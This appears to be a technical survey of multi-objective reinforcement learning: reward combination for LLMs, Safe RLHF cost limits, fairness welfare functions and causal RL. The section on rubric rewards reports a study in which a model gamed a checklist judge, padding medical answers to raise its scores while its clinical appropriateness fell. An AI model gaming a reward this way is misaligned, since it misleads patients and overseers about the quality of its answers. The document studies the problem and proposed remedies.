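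In tests on a 4B model, ORPG averaged 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness. GDPO scored 5.17 and 6.44, and GRPO scored slightly lower than GDPO on both. ORPG also had the highest average accuracy in mathematics, at 66.7%, but some of the extra accuracy may come from a different balance between correctness and length. Its AIME answers averaged about 4,600 tokens, while those of the three other methods averaged between 2,300 and 2,500. ORPG also has to compute a separate gradient for every reward, so each update requires more computation.

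### When models learn to satisfy the checklist

Developers increasingly use rubrics for tasks that a simple program can't check, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay. An AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) showed how badly this can go. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with such a reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising doctors wrote and that were not used in training. An AI judge from a different model family than the training judge scored both.

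| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The trained model wrote answers four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. A weighted sum can give a correct decision about urgency the same reward as a reminder to drink water, although the reminder is far easier to produce.

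The researchers could detect this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item with no analysis added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as it shifted when they paraphrased an answer without changing its meaning.

They also tested other explanations. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, so length alone was not the cause. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model restored it only when the model stopped learning. They then grouped the criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the criteria caused part of the loss, but most of it had other causes.

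The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. Suppose a group contains the decision about urgency and the reminder to drink water, with equal weights, and the model gets the decision right 10% of the time. Under a weighted sum, adding the reminder always earns half of the group's weight. Under ProRubric, adding it earns the full weight, but only when the decision is right, so the average gain is a tenth of the weight. Training with ProRubric still left appropriateness well below that of the untrained model. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gave cautious answers that missed most of the detailed requirements.

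The problem does not occur in every field. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but on writing tasks they almost always preferred the trained model's.

Other remedies change the weights or the order of training. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight towards criteria that the model's best answers still fail. Averaged over six benchmarks, this improved on the best fixed weighting by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train on one class of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or completeness. With a 4B model, this raised the score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics, from 0.690 to 0.716. They argue that averaging many criteria weakens the training signal by shrinking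 the differences between answers, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinkage.

Neither remedy has been shown to fix the problem found in the September study, where scores based on detailed rubrics rose while appropriateness fell. Both groups report HealthBench scores, which are the same kind of score. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that strict rules can lower average scores. Two of their baselines, one with hard rules that could veto an answer and one that focused on the answer's weakest criterion, scored lower on average than equal weighting on all three models.

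### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

Safe RLHF treats harmlessness as a limit instead of another reward. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the first ranking. A cost model learned from the second ranking and the safety labels, so that harmful answers should have a positive cost C and safe ones a negative cost. The aim is to

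maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit, as in other primal-dual methods.

Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round, and they also found the final model more helpful. Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). None of the seven fixed weights tested on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, matched the adjustable multiplier on both helpfulness and safety.

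The original goal was to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. Dai and colleagues replaced this with a limit on the average cost because the stricter limit is hard to train with.

### Stronger guarantees and limits on the worst answers

An average measured during training may also be wrong by chance. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), adds a safety test on data kept out of training and releases a model only if it passes with high confidence. Suppose the limit is 0, the measured average cost is −1 and the standard deviation is 10. With 100 test answers, an ordinary 95% upper bound on the true average is about 0.6, which is above the limit, so the model fails. With 500 answers, the bound is about −0.3 and the model passes. The test guards against unlucky samples, but a model with a good average can still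 give a few terrible answers.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with that of the original model. Their method, RAD, lines up the two models' costs from lowest to highest and measures how far the new model's cost is below the original's at each point. The limit is

∫ w(q) max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the costs that a fraction q of the original and new models' answers do not exceed, and w sets how much each part of the range counts. If all the weight is on the worst 5%, the limit concerns conditional value at risk.

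The formula adds up improvements without subtracting deterioration elsewhere. Suppose the original model's answers all have a cost of 0, while 90% of a new model's answers have a cost of −20 and the rest have a cost of 50. With equal weights, the improvement is 18, well above the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although the worst tenth is much worse than before. With all the weight on that tenth, the improvement would be 0 and the model would fail. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds in full only if no part of the range gets worse, which they say is typically almost true by the end of training.

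In tests on a 3B model, the cost model classified 93% of answers as safe after Safe RLHF and 88% to 97% after RAD, depending on RAD's weights. The version of RAD that focused on the worst answers had the highest share of safe answers, but was less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model. On HarmBench, a set of deliberately harmful requests, a separate AI judge rated its answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with the rest tied. These percentages varied by about seven points between training runs, so the test shows no clear advantage for this version. Two other versions that gave more weight to high costs did somewhat better, winning 28% and 30% of comparisons and losing 20% and 21%.

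### A reliable final model, or no retraining at all

Developers release the last model that training produces, so a multiplier that keeps overshooting is a practical problem. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, February 2026) proposes making a trial update of the policy and the multiplier before each real one. The algorithm then returns to the starting point and makes the real update, using the trial multiplier to change the policy and the trial policy to change the multiplier. Using these trial values, which estimate where the policy and multiplier are heading, damps the oscillation.

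Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can set the answers' probabilities freely. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy gets within a distance of the optimum that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. In their example, ordinary updates spiral away from the solution, but the example omits the penalty that RLHF normally applies for departing from the original model. That penalty can damp oscillation much as an entropy bonus does, so the example may exaggerate the problem.

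In July 2026, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, showed how to apply a cost limit without retraining the language model. For a given price λ, the best policy makes the probability of answer y proportional to

π₀(y) exp[(R(y) − λC(y)) / β],

where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from it. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a detailed answer, with reward 3 and cost 1, or a refusal, with reward 0 and cost −1. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the detailed answer has a probability of 73% and the average cost is 0.46. Raising λ to 1.5 makes the two equally likely, for an average cost of exactly 0. The average cost never rises with λ, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the right price. The system can then generate several answers to each new prompt and show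 the user the one with the highest R − λC.

This result also changes how to interpret the comparison with fixed weights in *Safe RLHF*. No fixed weight singled out the right policy for the delivery robot, but here the penalty for departing from the original model ensures that each weight has a single best policy. In theory, the right fixed weight therefore works as well as an adjustable multiplier. The seven weights that Dai and colleagues tried may not have included it.

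In tests on a 3B Llama model, choosing among several answers balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models. The learned models' scores may also reflect differences that matter little by any other measure. For methods that steer the model token by token, the calculated λ is only a rule of thumb, because the formula applies to complete answers.

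### The limit is only as good as the cost model

All of these methods limit the cost model's score, which is only an estimate of harm. In the last two rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model classified about 85% of test answers correctly as safe or harmful, but its rankings of pairs of answers by harmfulness matched people's only about three-quarters of the time. A cost model that mislabels 15% of safe answers and 15% of harmful ones would count 15% of a perfectly harmless language model's answers as harmful. A rise from 93% to 97% safe by a cost model's own count is therefore weak evidence of less harm, especially after training against that same cost model, because such training favours any harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

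Better statistics don't fix errors in the cost model. The safety test in HC-RLHF can show with high confidence that the average score is below the limit, but it cannot detect a type of harm that the cost model misses. RAD focuses on the worst answers, but this also works only if the cost model gives those answers high scores.

The fall in harmful answers from 53.1% to 2.5% is the strongest evidence that a learned cost can still be useful, because people judged the answers. Dai and colleagues also collected new answers and labels in every round and, from the second round on, added prompts written by researchers to provoke harmful answers. This lets the cost model learn from failures that the researchers find, but it doesn't protect against those they don't think to look for.

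## How can a policy share its benefits fairly among the people it affects?

If a policy affects several people or groups, the designer can define a separate reward for each one and treat each return as an objective. Fairness is then a rule for combining or comparing those returns. Suppose an agent controls a reservoir that supplies a hill village and a valley village. One policy gives the hill village a return of 9 and the valley village a return of 1, and another gives them 4 each. The equal policy helps the valley village but lowers the total from 10 to 8.

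### Four ways to combine returns

A welfare function turns everyone's returns into one number. The table applies four common ones to the two policies.

| Welfare function | How it scores two returns | (9, 1) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Adds them | 10 | 8 |
| Max-min | Takes the smaller | 1 | 4 |
| Nash welfare | Multiplies them | 9 | 16 |
| Generalised Gini | 2/3 of the smaller plus 1/3 of the larger | 3.67 | 4 |

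Only the utilitarian sum ranks (9, 1) higher. Max-min depends only on how the worst-off fare. In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) object that a max-min policy can therefore devote everything to people who are hard to help. For example, max-min ranks (1.1, 1.1) above (100, 1), unlike the other three functions.

Under Nash welfare, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20. Its ranking of policies also doesn't depend on the units of each return. If the designer measures the valley village's return in units a tenth of the size, the allocations become (9, 10) and (4, 40). Max-min then switches to the unequal policy, while Nash welfare still favours the equal one. But Nash welfare needs positive returns, so it doesn't work for objectives such as waiting time, where every reward is negative.

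The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from worst to best and takes a weighted sum, with weights that decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, chose it because it meets three conditions. A Pareto-dominated allocation never scores higher than the one that dominates it, swapping two people's returns doesn't change the score, and the score rises whenever a better-off person gives a worse-off person an amount smaller than the gap between them. The best policy still depends on the weights, and the equal policy scores highest here only if the worst-off village has more than 62.5% of the weight.

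### Fair on average or fair every time

Suppose the agent could also give 9 to the valley village and 1 to the hill village, and it tosses a coin each year to decide which village gets more. Both villages then average 5, so all four functions rank the coin toss above (4, 4), even though one village gets only 1 each year. If the designer instead applies the Gini function to each year and averages the scores, the coin toss gets 3.67 and the equal policy gets 4. The first method, which scores the average returns, uses scalarised expected returns (SER), and the second uses expected scalarised returns (ESR). As with the mining company's ore, the choice between them depends on whether a surplus in one year can make up for a shortage in another.

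When fairness is judged by average returns, the best policy can also depend on where a run starts. In an example from Cousins and colleagues, each action benefits one of two groups, and the agent maximises the smaller of their average returns. Normally, it should serve both groups equally often. But if one group starts with a bonus of 3 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent should serve that group only a third of the time, which gives both groups a return of 6. An observer therefore cannot judge from a single action whether the agent is fair.

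### Learning a fair policy

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms to maximise the Gini function of the expected returns. Their policy gradient versions repeat these steps:

1. Run the current policy and train a critic to predict a separate return for each user.
2. Average the predictions over the starting states and sort the users from worst-off to best-off.
3. Give the largest weight to the worst-off user, the next largest to the next user, and so on.
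4. Compute a policy gradient for each user, add up the weighted gradients, and change the policy in that direction.

With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, an extra unit for the valley village at (9, 1) counts twice as much as one for the hill village. The weights swap if the valley village overtakes the hill village.

The third algorithm, a form of Q-learning, applies the Gini function before averaging over what might happen next, so it maximises only a lower bound on the intended score. It also learns deterministic policies, although a randomised policy may be fairer.

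The test tasks were to protect sea otters and the abalone they eat, to control traffic lights for four roads, and to share bandwidth among 16 computers. In all three, the fair versions had higher Gini scores and less inequality than the originals, but the originals had better averages in the wildlife and traffic tasks. Q-learning did well in the wildlife task but less well in the traffic task, where a policy gradient version had the best Gini score. Siddique and colleagues calculated the wildlife scores from averages over 50 test runs, so those scores do not show whether each run was fair.

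### Learning fairness from past records

Experimenting on people can be risky, so an agent may have to learn from a fixed set of past decisions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, give a method for this. It maximises

Σ u(Jᵢ) − β D(μ, μ_data),

where Jᵢ is user i's expected return and u is a concave function. Taking u as the logarithm gives Nash welfare. D measures how far the policy's occupancy measure μ departs from that of the data, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

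FairDICE learns a weight for each user along with the values of states. For Nash welfare, the right weight for a user with return Jᵢ is 1/Jᵢ, so users with low returns count more. It then scores each recorded step by how much better it was than expected under these weights. The policy learns to imitate high-scoring steps and ignore the worst ones.

In a small example from the paper, action A gives two users returns of (1, 4) and action B gives them (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when the agent picks A 58% of the time, for average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. The weights are then 0.55 and 0.36, and both actions have a weighted value of 2. As with the delivery robot's penalty for noise complaints, the right fixed weights therefore do not single out the right mixture. The penalty for departing from the data makes the best policy unique. If the data contain A 70% of the time and β is 1, that policy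 picks A 66% of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a small building with three goals, each rewarding a different objective, using data from 300 runs of a random policy. Maximising the sum of the returns gave a total of 0.086 and a score of 0.50 on Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all returns are equal. Maximising Nash welfare raised the fairness score to 0.996, with a total of 0.082, about 5% lower.

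On five simulated robot tasks, FairDICE matched or exceeded the Nash welfare that other methods reached after a search over 30 sets of weights. The objectives were quantities such as a single robot's speed and energy use, so these tests provide little evidence about fairness between people.

### Limiting the gap between groups

A designer can also maximise the decision-maker's reward while keeping groups' average returns close. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, do this for a bank that maximises profit with a penalty for risk. Each applicant has a separate reward of 1 for every loan offer. The constraint is

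|J_majority − J_minority| ≤ ε,

where each J is a group's discounted rate of loan offers, between 0 and 1. If people never change groups and the states are few enough to list, a linear programme over the occupancy measure finds the best policy, as it does with a cost limit. With other kinds of individual reward, it is possible that no policy makes the groups exactly equal.

Wen and colleagues simulated such a bank with US credit scores. They assumed that a refusal makes an applicant less able to repay later, for example because the person turns to more expensive loans. They permitted a gap of up to 0.1.

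| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, ignores race | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that ignores later effects | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint that includes later effects | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The constraint removed most of the gap and reduced the bank's reward by about 0.3%. Modelling the later effects made less difference, although only the policy that included them met the limit without treating everyone alike. Wen and colleagues chose several settings by hand, including how much harm a refusal causes, so these figures do not predict what would happen at a real bank.

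### Never favouring a worse action

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, define fairness by how the learner chooses between actions. At every step, with high probability, it may not give one action a higher probability than another unless the favoured action has a higher long-term value:

Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′) implies π(a | s) ≥ π(a′ | s),

where Q\* is the expected return if the agent acts optimally after the action. A firm may then favour one group of applicants only if hiring from that group is better for the firm in the long run. This does not require equal outcomes, and a firm could hire from one group alone. Some optimal policy always satisfies the condition, so the difficulty lies in learning that policy without being unfair along the way.

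Jabbari and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n states. In each state, one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the learner has seen the last reward, the two actions might be equally good, so it must choose each with probability 1/2 in every state. Reaching the end takes n − 1 forward moves in a row. With 20 states, that takes about a million steps on average, compared with 19 for a learner that always moves forward. A learner that is fair in this exact sense can therefore need a number of steps exponential in the number of states.

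This problem remains if the learner may choose a worse action with slightly higher probability than a better one. It helps to let the learner favour a worse action only if the gap in value is within a set limit. Because of discounting, the learner then needs to look only a limited number of steps ahead to find which actions are nearly as good as the best.

Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-E³, acts at random in unfamiliar states until it can estimate the values of the actions. In familiar states, it uses only nearly optimal actions, either to reach unfamiliar states or to earn reward. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states but includes the factor k^(1/(1−γ)) for k actions. With two actions, this factor is about 1,000 when γ = 0.9 and 10³⁰ when γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that some exponential dependence on 1/(1−γ) is unavoidable, so the guarantee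 has little practical use when the agent has to plan far ahead.

### When equal approvals do harm

The simulated bank counts every loan offer as a benefit, but a loan that someone cannot repay may leave them worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied how lending rules change a group's credit scores.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. In a group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. If the bank lends only to the safest 20, the group's average score rises by 7 points. If a rule requires 50 approvals, the average rises by 8.5. If the bank has to approve 80 to match another group, it must lend to 30 people who will probably default,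 and the average falls by 3.5.

Liu and colleagues proved that equalising approval rates, either across whole groups or only among people who would repay, can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some cases, the rule causes harm that the bank would not have done without it. Calculations with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. Liu and colleagues also found that measurement error makes harm less likely. For instance, if scores understate a group's ability to repay, the extra loans go to people who are more likely to repay than their scores indicate. The model covers only one round of lending.

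*Performative Prediction* (2023) treats delayed impact as an example of a wider problem in which predictions change the population they describe. One remedy is to constrain the later effect, as *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) does. In the lending simulation, the designer could base each applicant's reward on a rise in credit score instead of a loan offer.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

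A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that this does the most harm to groups with little lending history, because a cautious bank treats uncertainty as risk and so never collects the missing data. The bank could instead lend to some applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is below its threshold but whose true chance might be above it. With a threshold of 70%, an applicant estimated at 65%, plus or minus 10 points, would be eligible.

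In simulations of ten quarters of lending, this kind of exploration made little difference. When the repayment data were biased, a model that also counted the estimated value of refused loans had much smaller gaps between groups, with little or no loss of profit. The reason is unclear, because Lee and colleagues' definition of utility credits the bank for refusing someone who would have defaulted, but their training formula credits a refused loan with its predicted profit. As written, the formula gives the model a higher score for predicting that refused applicants would repay, so the gaps may be smaller partly because the model predicts repayment too readily for applicants in general.

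Lee and colleagues think exploration could also violate European anti-discrimination law, because if the bank makes some loans at random, two nearly identical applicants may get different answers.

### Similar outcomes for similar patients

*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) compares whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages. The paper simulates blood pressure treatment for US adults aged 50 to 54, sorted into three groups by risk of heart disease. During training, a penalty reduces the gap between the outcome distributions of the two most different patients in each group. A further step moves each patient's estimated distribution towards that of the group's best-off patient.

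The main version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. Another version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes unreliable when two distributions barely overlap. The table shows discounted, health-adjusted years of life in the high-risk group.

| Training method | Best-off patient | Median patient | Worst-off patient |
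|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.78 | 18.64 | 17.06 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 19.78 | 19.63 | 19.37 |
| Kullback–Leibler version, penalty weight 0 | 17.96 | 16.88 | 16.13 |
| Kullback–Leibler version, penalty weight 0.5 | 13.62 | 13.53 | 13.37 |

With the Wasserstein penalty, the worst-off patient gained 2.3 years and the best-off lost nothing. This is possible because the simulated patients do not compete for treatment. But for the same reason, ordinary training should have already found the best treatment for each patient, so the gain suggests that ordinary training had not learned well for the worst-off. The method also changes the estimates, which can become more similar across patients without their health outcomes doing so. Chen and Marrero acknowledge that their constraint applies to learned distributions and that errors in the simulator would carry over to the treatment plans.

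### Can equality make everyone worse off?

The last two rows of the table illustrate what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 shrank the gap between the best-off and worst-off patients from 1.83 years to 0.25, but all three patients lost years of life. Chen and Marrero blame unstable training for this. In the low-risk group, the same change raised the worst-off patient from 26.37 to 27.08 years and lowered the best-off from 28.69 to 27.34.

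One reply is that the objection applies to limits on gaps, not to welfare functions. If the reservoir's only possible outcomes were (6, 5) and (4, 4), a rule of exact equality would require (4, 4), although both villages prefer (6, 5). All four welfare functions rank (6, 5) higher.

A designer who limits the gap can allow some tolerance. For example, a permitted gap of 1 would allow (6, 5). The designer could also require that nobody ends up with less than they would have had without the limit. Cousins and colleagues cite work by Harsh Satija and others that combines group fairness with a requirement to improve returns. However, a requirement that nobody loses can block redistribution altogether. If the only choices are (9, 1) and (4, 4), and the villages would get (9, 1) without the limit, the requirement rules out the equal policy because the hill village would get less.

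Defenders of equality can also reply that refusing people loans because of their race may be wrong even if equal treatment lowers every measured return. Whether a gap between groups is unjust then depends partly on its cause, which group averages do not show. It also depends on which inequalities a society wants to correct, and Cousins and colleagues argue that algorithm designers should not make that decision for it.

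## What does a causal model tell an agent that average outcomes do not?

An agent needs a structural causal model to work out what would have happened in the same case if the action had been different. This model is a set of equations with random inputs, in which each equation computes one variable from others.

Take the delivery robot that falls into the canal on one towpath trip in ten and never falls on the road. Suppose ice causes many of the falls and also makes the robot late on the road, and the robot cannot see the ice. A trip could then follow these equations:

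fall = 1 if route = towpath and U < 0.05 + 0.25 × ice, otherwise 0

late = 1 if route = road and ice = 1, otherwise 0

The model's noise consists of two random inputs. Ice is 1 on 20% of days and 0 on the others, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. The robot falls on 5% of dry towpath trips and 30% of icy ones, or 10% overall. In a longer process, each step has an equation s′ = f(s, a, u) with a new draw of the noise u. Averaging over u gives the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of a Markov decision process, so the equations contain more information than the probabilities, including everything in them.

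### Observing, intervening and looking back

The route also needs an equation, which depends on who chooses the route. Suppose a human operator, who could see the ice, used to send the robot along the towpath only on dry days. In the operator's records, 5% of towpath trips end in the canal, so the observed probability P(fall | towpath) is 0.05.

An intervention replaces the equation for the route with a fixed choice and leaves the other equations alone. If the company orders the robot to take the towpath every day, the robot falls on 10% of trips. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this probability as P(fall | do(towpath)).

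A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened. Suppose the robot, under the company's order, took the towpath this morning and fell. Would it have been late if it had taken the road? Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, set out the standard calculation, which has three steps:

1. Infer the noise. Icy trips that end in a fall make up 6% of all trips, and dry ones 4%. Given the fall, the probability of ice is therefore 6/10, or 60%, instead of the usual 20%.
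2. Change the action. Set the route to the road, but keep the new probability of ice.
3. Recompute. The robot is late on the road whenever there is ice, so it would have been late with probability 60%.

On average, the road makes the robot late only 20% of the time. The fall is evidence about the morning's conditions, and the 20% figure is not conditioned on it.

### What an agent learns by acting

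An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that acts and watches the results is already intervening. Schulte and Poupart argue that it therefore learns the real effects of its actions, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices.

In their sports example, a player near the goal shoots if healthy and holds back if injured, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Each is healthy half the time. A player who learns from experience knows about any injury and correctly finds that a shot taken in good health scores with probability 1/2. A coach who has only the match records also sees half of all shots go in. But if the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would score, because half the players would be injured. If a player near the goal held back, a shot would have had no chance of scoring, because the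 player must have been injured.

The player can answer "What if I had shot instead of passing?" from ordinary experience. It is harder to answer "I failed to score; what if I had shot?" because the failure, like the robot's fall, is evidence about hidden conditions. Schulte and Poupart show that hindsight questions like the second need a causal model even when the agent collects all its own data.

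An agent can learn a causal model without a designer writing it down. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network with ordinary reinforcement learning on many problems with different causal structures. The network learned to choose informative interventions and make counterfactual predictions in new problems. It had to learn from its training problems what a formal method would take from explicit equations, so its predictions should be trusted only on new problems that resemble those.

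### When records mislead

Records of other people's decisions can mislead an agent if some factor, called a confounder, influenced both the decisions and their outcomes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to the rest. Patients given treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. Treatment 1 is slightly worse, with a cut-off of 0.3 in one setting of the example.

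| | Recovery rate in the records | Recovery rate if everyone got it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 37.5% | 30% |

Treatment 0 looks useless because only the oldest patients received it, and they would not have recovered with either treatment. An agent that learned from these records without the ages would choose treatment 1 for everyone, and a quarter of the patients it could have cured would stay ill.

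The usual remedy is to compare treatments among patients of the same age z, then average over the ages in the whole population:

P(recovery | do(x)) = Σ P(recovery | x, z) P(z), summed over z.

Even that method fails here because no patient younger than 0.8 received treatment 0, so the records contain nothing to compare for these patients. For the method to work, the confounder must be recorded, and every action must have been tried at least sometimes in every kind of case.

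Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help either. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any Markov decision process with possible hidden confounding, another process would produce the same recorded transition probabilities and average rewards but respond differently to an agent's interventions. In their stock-keeping example, a hidden operating error influences both the manager's purchases and the day's profit. In the records, average profit is 0.1 a day for every decision at every stock level, so no decision looks better than another. An agent that made the purchases itself could earn 0.82 a day with a simple fixed rule.

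Records and experiments are sometimes more useful together. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, a casino has two slot machines, and gamblers' choices between them depend on how drunk they are and which machine is blinking. The casino adjusts the payouts to exploit this. Gamblers who choose freely win 15% of the time on either machine. When inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, the gamblers win 30% of the time on either machine. Because the two averages are equal, standard learning algorithms do no better than guessing. But half of the randomly assigned gamblers get the machine they would have chosen, and they win 15% of the time. The other half must therefore win 45% of the time to bring the average to 30%. Gamblers do best by noticing which machine they are about to play and playing the other. An ordinary learner can find this rule once the intended choice is part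 of the state.

### Why no experiment shows both outcomes

The potential outcomes of a case are the results it would have under each available action, and only one of them happens. If a patient takes one treatment, we can't observe how the same patient would have done on the other that day. Even a perfect experiment therefore gives only the average outcome of each action, not how the outcomes under different actions are related within each case.

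Suppose a default action succeeds in 50% of cases and a new action in 60%. The new action is better on average, but it may still fail in some cases where the default would have succeeded. Call the share of these cases h. Then both actions succeed in 50% − h of cases, only the new one succeeds in 10% + h, and neither does in 40% − h. No share can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 40%.

| How the outcomes pair up | Made worse | Made better | Succeed either way | Fail either way |
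|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Independent outcomes | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Most harm | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

In general, if the default succeeds with probability p and the new action with probability q, h lies between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q). If the two outcomes are independent, h is p(1 − q), which here is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

Two structural causal models can predict the same average outcomes but differ in how many people an action leaves worse off. Suppose a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, describes each case, and the default succeeds if U is below 0.5. In the first model, the new action succeeds if U is below 0.6, so nobody is worse off than under the default. In the second, it succeeds if U is at least 0.4, so 40% of cases are worse off. Any experiment that can try only one action per case gives the same results under both models, because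 the default succeeds in 50% of cases and the new action in 60%. An agent therefore can't learn from such experiments whether the new action would break a rule against leaving people worse off than they would have been.

More detailed averages can narrow the range. Suppose half of the cases are of a recognisable type in which the default always works and the new action works 20% of the time. In the other half, the default never works and the new action always does. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%, but now h is exactly 40%, all of it in the first half. An agent that can tell the types apart would succeed every time by using the default for the first type and the new action for the second.

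### Causal graphs and path-specific effects

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the equation for the second, but it omits the numbers in the equations. A two-headed arrow marks a possible hidden common cause. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the graph fruit → vitamin C → scurvy. There is no arrow directly from fruit to scurvy because fruit prevents scurvy only through vitamin C.

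A path is a chain of arrows that visits no variable twice, whichever way the arrows point. Effects travel only along paths whose arrows all point forward. In the clinic, the path treatment ← age → recovery made the records misleading because it links treatment and recovery without carrying any effect of treatment.

One action can affect an outcome along several paths. Suppose customers rate the delivery robot by

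rating = 10 − 0.1 × minutes − 2 × noise level.

On its slow setting, the robot takes 40 minutes and has a noise level of 0. On its fast setting, it takes 20 minutes and has a noise level of 1. Both settings get a rating of 6, so the total effect of speed is zero. A path-specific effect is the part that travels along chosen paths. To find the effect through delivery time, let the time change as if the robot were fast, and keep the noise as if it were slow:

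rating(20 minutes, noise 0) − rating(40 minutes, noise 0) = 8 − 6 = 2.

The effect through noise is 4 − 6 = −2. With this simple formula, the two parts add up to the total, but they may not if the paths interact, for example if noise annoys customers more during a long delivery.

No trip at either setting takes 20 minutes in silence, so changing only the speed cannot separate these two effects. If the company could fit a silencer, it could test the combination directly, but often no such test is possible. For example, a person's sex may affect a hiring decision through both their choice of degree and an employer's prejudice, and research on discrimination tries to separate these paths.

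Causal graphs can also reduce the number of experiments an agent needs. Bareinboim and colleagues call the programme of giving agents causal assumptions as well as data causal reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues list faster learning, transfer to new tasks, explanation, fairness and safety among its aims. In one simulation from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, an agent could set any combination of three variables, or none. An agent that tried every combination earned about 656 fewer units of reward over 10,000 rounds than one that always made the best choice. The shortfall was only 281 for an agent that used the graph to rule out combinations that could never be best and to reuse data from one combination when judging another. That agent had the correct graph, but a wrong one could have ruled out the best choice.

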